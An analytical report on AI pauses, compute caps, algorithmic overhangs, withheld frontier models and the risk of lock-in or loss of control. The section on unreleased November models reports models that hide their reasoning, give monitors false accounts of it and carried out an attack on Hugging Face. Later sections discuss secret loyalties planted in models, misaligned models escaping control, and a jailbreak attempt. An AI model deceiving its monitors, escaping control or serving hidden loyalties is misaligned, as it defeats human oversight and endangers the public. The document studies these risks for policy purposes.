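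Scale dependence makes an algorithmic overhang smaller, because researchers under a cap will miss some methods, but it also makes the overhang harder to see. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 calculations and 4-fold in one of 10^25. An inspector who tested the method during a cap would see almost no progress, and the first large run after the cap would get the full fourfold gain. But developers would need a few large runs to find out which of their many modest-looking methods gain so much more at large scale, and this would spread the jump out a little.

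### If experiments are all that matters

The strongest argument that methods would dry up comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues connect them with two equations:

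*time horizon = F(A × C)*

*rate of change of A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

Here *C* is the compute for training, *E* is the compute for experiments, and *A* is the efficiency of methods. β and λ again adjust for ideas becoming harder to find and for duplicated work. After a while, *A* settles into growing λ/β times as fast as *E*. If *C* and *E* both grow at a rate *g*, the growth rate of the time horizon is

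*γ × (1 + λ/β) × g*

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1 percent. Everything in front of *g* is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. OpenAI's spending plans in 2025 had compute growth slowing from about 2028. On those plans, the model delays AI that can do month-long tasks half of the time from 2029 to 2033.

The halving follows because experiments are the only input to the second equation that a developer can increase. In this model, more or better researchers can't make up for missing chips, and neither can AI. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is simple and plausible, but they acknowledge that it is contestable and rules out an explosion driven by software alone. They checked the model against families of Llama and Qwen models and found that the time horizon rises with training compute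 at a similar rate in both. But that only tests the first equation, not whether finding new methods takes more compute.

In an appendix to the paper, research depends on labour as well as compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, λ/β is 1, and both have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves but labour keeps growing as before, the time horizon grows 37.5 percent more slowly, rather than 50 percent. If AI also doubles the growth rate of labour, the slowdown is only 12.5 percent. The result is therefore much less pessimistic if AI can do research and research is short of labour.

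Even the version without labour allows some overhang, because methods keep improving after compute for experiments stops growing, though more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has been rising about 3.5-fold a year. Starting from that rate, with β set to 1 for illustration, efficiency would rise 2.25-fold in the first year of a freeze and about 7-fold in five years, compared with 525-fold in five years if compute kept growing as before. In this model, a short freeze therefore still lets a good part of the usual progress accumulate, but a long one prevents most of it.

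### AI researchers on a fixed number of chips

AI can now do much of the research itself, and better methods make it cheaper to run. A developer with a fixed number of chips could therefore keep adding AI researchers. Davidson describes when this would be enough to speed up progress without any new hardware, using the ratio

*r = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs*

If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, which find the next improvements faster. If *r* is below 1, improvements come more slowly over time.

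Scale-dependent methods might make past values of *r* too high, because some of the measured gain came from larger training runs. Davidson agrees but thinks the error is small if companies compare each model with the one before it. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the newer model, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale, the old methods would need only 2.5 × 10^25 calculations to match the new ones, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Using the lower figure reduces *r* by about a quarter, which could matter if *r* was only just above 1. Gundlach and colleagues find a much larger effect because they measure against a design from before 2017, and training runs have grown enormously since then.

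Only the companies can do this calculation properly, and Davidson wants them to publish it. Public evidence is limited to small cases. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. By April 2026, AI agents had made four of the recent contributions. Muon, a training technique that became known through the contest, was later used to train two very large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, so at least some methods that work on eight chips also work at scale. Patel and Han add that AI could easily test ways of selecting better data, which was the larger source of gains in their experiments.

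None of this settles whether AI researchers would eventually run out of useful small experiments, and the estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* support both answers. I expect research to slow under a tight compute cap but not stop, and to slow less in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

### What American export controls have shown

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This is the closest thing to a real test of a compute cap, and at first sight methods seem to have kept improving under it. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which R1 was built, took less than 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25, about ten times as many, for its largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier, and DeepSeek's model did better on most benchmarks. Five months of ordinary progress in methods would explain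 only part of that gap, a factor of 1.6 if efficiency improves 3-fold a year or 5.5 if it improves 60-fold.

Some of the savings look like a response to scarcity. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with the American rules, and its engineers wrote software to work around the delays. But Meta is an easy company to beat on this measure, because it had plenty of chips and chose a simple design that uses the entire model for every word.

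The export controls were also always far looser than the caps that might stop research. Barnett argues in the study of 36 improvements that China already had enough chips for the experiments behind most new methods, so the controls were unlikely to slow its progress in methods. They made the largest training runs harder but didn't restrict small experiments. Chip smuggling makes it difficult to know how much compute Chinese developers had.

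Copying is a bigger problem for the comparison. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett's catalogue lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five itself. That share is probably too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek could read about the other 12, some of which may have come from people with far more compute. Developers can also copy through distillation, in which they train a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. Distilled models look very efficient because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted. Ho and colleagues left them out of their calculation for this reason.

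Export controls are decent evidence that one country can keep up for a while with fewer chips, but weak evidence about what would happen under a worldwide cap. If every leading developer had to stop, there would be no stronger models to learn from and fewer large experiments to read about.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

The most interesting evidence of stored-up methods may come from OpenAI, which was under no restraint. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure equivalent to the perplexity that OpenAI wants to limit, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR's analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), plots 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year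 since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

One explanation is that AI has started to speed up research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic one, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman similarly described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. OpenAI could also use its accumulated compute for a quick series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

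If gw is right, OpenAI's pretraining has already gone through something like a pause followed by a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Nine months at the new rate lower loss by as much as five years at the old one. That would be rapid catch-up, and it would support the view that methods stored up during a pause are put to use quickly afterward.

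The jump looks much smaller in what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long answers. It may also be partly because OpenAI kept improving its models by other means while pretraining was stuck, so users never experienced a pause. The loss figures are also somewhat doubtful. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI used little test text, and that a change in how its models split text into pieces might have distorted the comparison.

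Loss falls roughly with the logarithm of chips and methods combined, so a sevenfold faster fall means raising their combined yearly growth factor to the seventh power, not multiplying older estimates of algorithmic progress by seven. If OpenAI's combined growth in pretraining had been twofold a year, it would now be about 140-fold. If it had been 13-fold, METR's general rate for early 2026, it would now be about 80 million-fold, which is absurd. This suggests that OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining was unusually slow, as gw supposes.

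The older estimates could be far too low for 2027 because they average over several years, most of them before AI did much research. If loss keeps falling as fast as in the new data after OpenAI has used up its backlog of research, the backlog will no longer explain the speed, and each month of a badly designed pause would store up more algorithmic progress than the older estimates imply.

### Which caps would store up methods

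A cap on the largest training runs would let the most algorithmic progress build up, because research could continue in smaller runs. At METR's rates for early 2026, the first full-size run after a one-year cap could have 13 times as much effective compute. If methods improved only as fast as in Patel and Han's small experiments, the increase would be about fivefold, plus any further gain from using those methods at larger scale.

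OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss has a similar problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worry that developers would use the wait to find better ways to train models, which is how an algorithmic overhang forms.

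Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast (range 35 to 75 percent) as capability among the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies follow the same pattern, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because the companies would move people and chips to work the limit didn't cover. The progress that continued would at least be visible, but better pretraining methods would accumulate unseen.

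Other limits leave fewer methods unused:

| Rule | Research on methods | Unused methods when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | Continues in smaller runs | Many, some with gains that only appear at scale |
| Cap on pretraining loss | Continues, with more work on later stages of training | Mostly better pretraining methods |
| Cap on the share of compute for capability research | Slows, then recovers as total compute grows | Some, if the share is too small for large runs |
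| Freeze on chips, with no limit on how developers use them | Slows if experiments are the bottleneck | Few, because developers apply each method as they find it |
| Cap on training runs combined with a ban on capability research | Mostly stops | Few, apart from secret work |

The freeze on chips avoids an algorithmic overhang by letting AI improve, so it doesn't help anyone who wants capabilities to stand still. They would need to limit research as well as chips or training runs. MIRI's draft treaty does both, and it needs to, because its limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100s, and eight would have been enough for about half of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue.

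Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that restrictions aimed at human researchers are far less effective once AI can do their work.

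## What builds up when finished models are withheld

After a pause, developers need months to turn idle chips and unused methods into a much stronger model, but a company could release a finished model it had withheld to millions of people in a day. Withholding finished models therefore builds up the kind of progress that can arrive most suddenly. It may not slow AI development at all, because the company can use the withheld model to build the next one.

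### Delaying release without delaying research

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models, which outsiders can't use, from internally deployed models, which do privileged work inside a developer and may also be public. Unreleased models create the deployment gap, and internally deployed ones can speed up research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release because decisions outsiders can't examine affect how fast later public models improve.

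If a company releases every model three months after finishing it, the public gets the same models at the same intervals, three months late, so a steady delay doesn't cause a jump by itself. But three months cover more progress as AI progress speeds up. In Li Gan's model of the decisive period at full speed, a three-month delay puts the public 4 percent of the capability index behind the company at month 3, 20 percent at month 15 and 51 percent at month 18, when the company's AI surpasses top experts. If the company instead stopped releasing models at month 6 and released its best one at month 18, the public would go from 10 percent of the index to the top in a day.

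In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would use their strongest model to train cheaper ones and sell only those. Customers would then see regular releases but have little idea how far these lagged behind the strongest model.

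### Learning from each generation

OpenAI once imagined AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that this was why the company at first withheld GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards. It now sees AGI as one point in a long series of systems. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, it releases each system and learns from it how to make the next one safe.

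Suppose four generations of models come out a year apart. After each release, a bank regulator can see which frauds have become easier, change a rule and check whether the change worked. If all four come out together, the regulator has to deal with every new fraud at once, using rules it wrote for much weaker models.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a more technical argument. It assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. If so, a developer can prepare for the next few steps by extending current trends, but only if it knows what its models can already do. Iterative deployment helps because millions of users will probably find abilities that the developer missed.

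Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements that are rare and neither too large nor too general. If a company released a model several generations ahead of the last public one, everyone outside the company would see an improvement that was both large and general, even if its developers had seen only smooth progress.

Withholding a model may also leave its developer less informed about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what a released system can do at about the time of its release, but that it is unclear whether companies test internal systems in the same way. A company could publish test results for a withheld model, which would help governments plan, but the results wouldn't show how people would misuse the model or come to depend on it.

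### What release gives away

The main argument against release is that it gives dangerous abilities to everyone, including people who want to do harm. Testing a model beforehand doesn't fully solve this. Shah and colleagues point out that someone outside the company may find a technique that makes a released model much more capable, suddenly giving users abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

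Releasing a model also helps rivals copy it. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to distil its Claude models into competing models in authoritarian countries. Such copying shortens the lead that a late pause would depend on.

Releasing a model earns money for developing the next one, so withholding it can slow development a little. But a company that withholds only its newest model can keep selling older ones, and it can use the chips that would have served the new model's customers for research.

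Some people think OpenAI gives these dangers too little weight. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of leaning towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does allow for exceptions, and might limit a risky model to trusted users or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

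### Nine weeks without Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to trusted users but not to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The users were large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

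The public got a version on 9 June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two forms of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which passed requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it.

The delay lasted nine weeks from the announcement, but the gap between staff and public access was longer. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* cites a METR chart showing that most Anthropic employees could use an early version from late February, about three and a half months before the public.

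A moderate jump followed. Fable 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made public, and Anthropic put it in a tier above its Opus models. But partners who had used the Preview could expect Mythos 5 to be only comparable or somewhat stronger, so the public had mostly caught up with a model that already existed. The jump was also smaller because Anthropic had improved its public models in the meantime, from Opus 4.6 in April to Opus 4.8 in June.

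The hacking ability that had prompted the delay never reached the public all at once. When Anthropic upgraded both models on 1 September, it again limited the Mythos version to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals.

Defenders made good but limited use of the time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would get access. The slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting them fixed, which the model sped up less than finding them.

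Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. That seems plausible given the four-month lag of downloadable models, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. A company that withholds a dangerous model can give defenders a head start, but it can't keep the ability out of circulation for long.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a theoretical study, supports giving defenders that head start. It compares releasing each new model to everyone with giving it to defenders while attackers stay one generation behind. In this comparison, early access for defenders lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. The gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the models are. Some of the inputs are estimates from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

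It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were ready. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that gets around a model's safeguards in general), but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic may have finished the work that week or accepted weaker safeguards than it first intended.

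### Nineteen days under a government order

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on 12 June. Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available.

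According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says it found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It also complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

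The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users around the world got Fable 5 back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce". Users returned to the same model they had on 12 June, so there was no jump in capability. A new filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests than before.

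The order lasted nineteen days, which was too short for a new generation of models to accumulate. Unlike a normal delay in public release, it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have slowed the company's research as well as its releases if it had lasted for months.

### The unreleased models of November

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by late November Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

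In this case the delay is open-ended, and nobody can yet say whether a jump will follow. The reason is also different. Anthropic withheld Mythos mainly because people might misuse it, a problem it could partly solve by filtering customers' requests. The models in Mills' report have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Filtering requests does little about a model that deceives its own developer.

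Withholding such a model doesn't keep outsiders safe either. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The public gets glimpses of what these models can do. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of others. Mathematicians can learn a lot from these results about what is coming, but hospitals and tax offices can learn little.

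The gap had been fairly modest until the autumn. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on AECI, a capability index, or 5.4 points counting the time when Fable 5 was unavailable. If those points are worth about as much as the points on Epoch AI's index, a 5-point lead is two and a half months of progress, well short of several generations. The gap Mills describes sounds much wider, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

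If companies kept their best models internal for good, there might never be a sudden release. The gap between internal and public models could keep growing, and people would encounter the internal models indirectly, through products and discoveries made with them.

### Abilities that are public but unused

People may not use everything a released model can do. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that models have improved so fast that several overhangs have formed around them, and that slowing down would give the leading companies time to reduce them. Thompson believes that Amodei's concern for safety is sincere but notes that slowing down would also suit the companies' business interests.

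One of these is what Thompson calls the capability overhang, which has a lot to do with harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work as an agent. Earlier in 2026, Thompson argued that Claude Opus 4.5 became so useful in late 2025 because of changes to Anthropic's harness rather than the model release itself. If so, a model can be public for some time before anyone gets its full benefit, and a better harness can then produce a jump in usefulness without a new model.

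The companies have a commercial reason to want time for this work. If customers need a model and harness that are closely integrated, a company that supplies both can charge more. Thompson has become less sure that customers need this, partly because Microsoft's harness can switch between models from different companies. The commercial interest is a reason to check whether a company's proposed slowdown would also restrict the company in ways that hurt its own business, though it doesn't show that the safety case for slowing down is wrong.

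If companies withhold new models and keep developing, people may still learn to use the old ones better, but the next release will differ more from what they have learned to use. Slowing development while existing models stay public has the opposite effect, because users and institutions can catch up with what is already available.

### Release first, research afterwards

Some people would therefore reverse the usual order and let the public use a model before its developer can use it to build the next one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) suggests adding a condition to Amodei's proposed waiting period: the model must be public during the wait, for at least 90 days. Patel thinks this would help people improve alignment step by step. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule also limits research to older models, but doesn't require anyone to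 release them.

Brinton proposes a simpler version with no waiting period, in which companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton doesn't think this would slow AI enough by itself, but expects it to leave the companies' revenue and the American lead over China largely intact. The rule would also let outsiders see an intelligence explosion as it happened.

The Mythos case suggests how much difference Patel's version could make. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, so Anthropic could have started using the underlying model for research 90 days later, on 7 September, or on 26 September if the count had paused during the government's order. Most of its employees had been able to use an early version since late February, so the rule would have kept the model out of AI research for more than six months, far longer than a 90-day wait that began when the company finished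 training.

But that assumes Anthropic would still have waited until June to release it. Under either rule, a company that wants to use its best model for research has a strong reason to release it early, perhaps before the safeguards are ready. Early release would also give rivals more chances to copy it. A strict regulator could block the release, but then its judgment of what is safe for the public would also determine how fast AI research goes, and companies would press hard for approval.

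Filtered versions are another difficulty. If the release of Fable 5 entitled Anthropic's researchers to use Mythos 5, they would be working with abilities that the public had never tested. If it didn't, the company would have to choose between giving everyone a model skilled at hacking and leaving its strongest model out of AI research. Brinton's title suggests that the company should leave it out. That would hamper safety research if the model was also the best one for that work, unless the rule exempted it, and such an exemption would be hard to audit.

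Under either rule, a company could still use older, public models to help train stronger ones and keep the new models to itself. The deployment gap could still grow, but more slowly, because the company couldn't use the withheld models to help build their successors.

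## Whether a shorter decisive period makes lock-in likelier

A longer decisive period isn't obviously safer than a shorter one. A company or government that keeps a far stronger model to itself could use it to take power, and the longer it holds the model, the more chances it has to try. Some ways of taking power permanently also need time, though others work best when everyone else is rushed.

### How AI could make an arrangement permanent

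Past rulers have died, their successors have wanted different things, and their institutions have drifted from their original purpose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how AGI could remove these limits on how long a regime's aims last. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of police and military robots. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident could destroy them all. To check whether the AGI's aims had drifted as it learned, the government could reload the original and compare the two. Two rival states could enforce a treaty in much the same way, as long as each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

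MacAskill takes this argument from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say that lock-in happens when people start out really uncertain about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run and then become much less uncertain. By this definition, a ruler who will never change course counts as locked in, even if they could.

Lock-in could also happen through people instead of institutions. A ruler might live indefinitely or train an AGI to imitate them closely. Most future beings will probably be AIs whose designers could choose their values, so a dictator might not need to watch a population built to be loyal. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future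 could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover.

Many of these technologies would probably arrive after the decisive period, but that period could still determine who controls them and which rules the first AIs with real power enforce. MacAskill expects explosive technological progress after AGI to bring many of these changes within years or decades, so the future could go from open to largely settled "quite suddenly".

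### What speed makes easier

Speed is most dangerous when people need a fixed amount of time to respond. Suppose a parliament needs a year to pass a law on who may command military AI, and starts on the first day of the decisive period. If the period lasts 18 months, the law passes six months before it ends. If the period lasts 11 months, AI surpasses top experts before the law passes. But if a year's pause comes before those 11 months, and the parliament starts work when the pause starts, the law passes by the time the decisive period begins.

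In Gan's model, developers cross the upper half of the climb in under three months with or without an early pause. If a threat becomes visible only at the midpoint, a parliament that needs a year to respond is too late either way. Compression does the most harm when it prevents a response that would otherwise have been just possible.

Rushed decisions can also last longer than anyone intended. A government might have its military AIs obey the head of government, because soldiers already do, and plan to add a role for the courts later. If the AIs are strong enough by then to stop the change, the temporary arrangement could become permanent even though nobody planned a coup.

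If everyone pauses, faster progress afterwards doesn't clearly favour whoever is ahead. People often argue that speed helps the leader, because a lead of a few months covers more capability when progress is fast. But suppose two developers in Gan's model have equal numbers of chips, and when the leader reaches the Automated Coder, the follower has the AI that the leader had three months earlier. Without a pause, the follower is 75 percent of the way up the capability index when the leader reaches the top, and arrives 29 days later. If both pause for a year at the start, the follower is again at 75 percent when the leader finishes, but arrives only 21 days later. So the pause doesn't widen the gap in capability, and it shortens the time that the leader has the strongest AI to itself. However, it doesn't similarly speed up courts, voters or countries without leading developers.

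### What time makes easier

People plotting to seize power also need time. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of how AI could lead to lock-in, includes coups that rely on secret loyalties, meaning hidden objectives that make an AI serve a particular person or group. The plotters have to plant the loyalty in a model during training, then wait for the army or government to depend on that model. A longer period gives that dependence more time to develop, but it also gives auditors more time to find the hidden objective. A pause stops new training runs, which makes planting a loyalty harder, but it doesn't stop a compromised model that is already in use from spreading.

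The overview also lists overt loyalties and better surveillance. These can grow gradually, one contract or emergency power at a time, and citizens may take years to get used to them. Bostrom warns that a pause exempting national security could make AI-assisted coups more likely, because military projects get less democratic oversight. A pause would also keep the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, some of which stronger AI might have helped to reduce.

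More time also helps misaligned systems, because a model that would escape its developers' control given the right opportunity is more likely to get one the longer it is in use.

### Crossing the same ground at different speeds

These arguments support opposite conclusions, but separating state hazard from step hazard makes them easier to compare. State hazard grows with the time spent at a capability level, as with the misaligned model waiting for an opportunity. Step hazard comes from each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave.

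Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out how the danger adds up when technology advances faster. They count it by steps of technology instead of by months:

*danger of a step = danger per month × months spent on the step*

If progress goes twice as fast, developers spend half as long on each step. So if the danger per month rises with speed to the power ζ, then

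*danger of a step ∝ speed^ζ ÷ speed = speed^(ζ − 1)*

and everything depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. After a year's pause at the start of the decisive period, developers in Gan's model cross the upper half of the index 38 percent faster than at full speed.

| How danger per month depends on speed | ζ | Total danger when crossing 38 percent faster |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't (pure state hazard) | 0 | 28 percent lower |
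| In proportion to speed | 1 | Unchanged |
| With the square of speed | 2 | 38 percent higher |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, or leaves it unchanged. One reason is that stopping permanently at a dangerous level of technology makes an eventual catastrophe inevitable. They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so the danger may rise at first and then fall. In one illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they find that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and could easily be high.

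Readers of similar earlier work raised two good objections. One reader of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that if only state hazard mattered, developing all future technology in an instant would be almost perfectly safe. That is hard to believe, and the 2024 paper does consider danger from the advances themselves. Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, doubted that speeding through the most dangerous period makes sense if the peak danger is very high, as it might be with AGI. This reader suggested lowering the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

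### A year's pause with no safety progress

Gan applies this accounting to the decisive period in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, with a probability of 75 percent at full speed, the AI Futures Project's figure. To add up danger over time, Gan uses cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of

*1 − e^(−H)*

so 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that step hazard per month is proportional to speed.

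Suppose that developers pause for 12 months at the start and that safety research achieves nothing during the pause or after it. Waiting adds to *H* because the AI they already have is still running, but it adds only 0.028 because that AI isn't yet very dangerous. After the pause, they have more chips, so they get through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces state hazard by 0.201. Step hazard doesn't change, because they take the same steps. Overall, *H* falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent.

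This is close to the reverse of the usual overhang worry, because the compression itself lowers the risk. Only an early pause has this effect. The longer developers wait to pause, the more dangerous the AI they have during the pause, and a 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. By the same equations, a pause at the midpoint, in month 15, would raise it by about 8 points if safety research still achieved nothing. The late pause that many people favour therefore depends much more on using the time well than an early one does.

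In Gan's model, slowing down without stopping also raises the risk when nobody learns anything. Cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute throughout the period raises it by 5.4 points. Requiring developers to do research with AI at least 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because much of the added time comes late, when state hazard is highest.

This result depends heavily on the equal split between state and step hazard. The early pause would lower the risk by about 10 points if all the danger were state hazard, and would make no difference if it were all step hazard. The benefit is also smaller when takeoff is slow. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed, the early pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points, and a pause helps if it starts before month 30.

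### When the faster climb does harm

Gan notes that the result could reverse if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. That could happen if developers test each model less carefully when the next one is only weeks away, or if several new models cause problems at the same time and there aren't enough people to deal with them.

Suppose step hazard per month rises with the square of speed and everything else in Gan's model stays the same. The lower part of the climb speeds up by more than 38 percent, so the danger-weighted average of step hazard across the index rises by about 41 percent. That adds 0.287 to *H*, which more than offsets the reduction of 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 78 percent. The pause stops helping when ζ reaches about 1.6, so hazard has to rise quite a bit faster than speed before compression does net harm, at least for a pause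 at the start.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can raise this threshold. If a society already sacrifices some consumption for safety, and chooses how much optimally, a brief acceleration lowers the danger as long as

*ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)*

where β is how strongly these sacrifices reduce the danger, and γ, which is above 1 here, is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a β of 1.5 and a γ of 2, the threshold is 2.5, so even hazard that rises with the square of speed would favour going faster.

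The threshold is higher partly because of an assumption that one safety measure can cover several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every laboratory in the area, however many experiments they are running. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that other measures, such as safety equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory. They also assume that policymakers adjust immediately and choose well, which would be hard for governments during an 11-month climb.

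### From loss of control to lock-in

None of these models measures lock-in itself. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is a loss of control to AI. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, it is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A permanent AI takeover would be one form of lock-in, but Gan's model doesn't cover a president who uses obedient AI to stay in office forever. The results apply to human rulers only by analogy, and the 4.7-point figure can't be used for them.

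In the analogy, state hazard is the chance each month that someone uses existing AI to take power permanently. Step hazard is the chance that an advance in AI gives someone the opportunity to do so before anyone else can react.

Step hazard for lock-in could well rise faster than speed. Suppose that each major advance creates an opening for a usurper, that institutions take three months to close it, and that a coup needs two openings at the same time, perhaps one from better surveillance and one from loyal military robots. If six advances come in 18 months, an average of one opening exists at any time. If the same six come in nine months, the average is two. If advances arrive at random, doubling the average number of openings makes pairs four times as common. Since the period also lasts half as long, the total danger doubles, as it does when ζ is 2.

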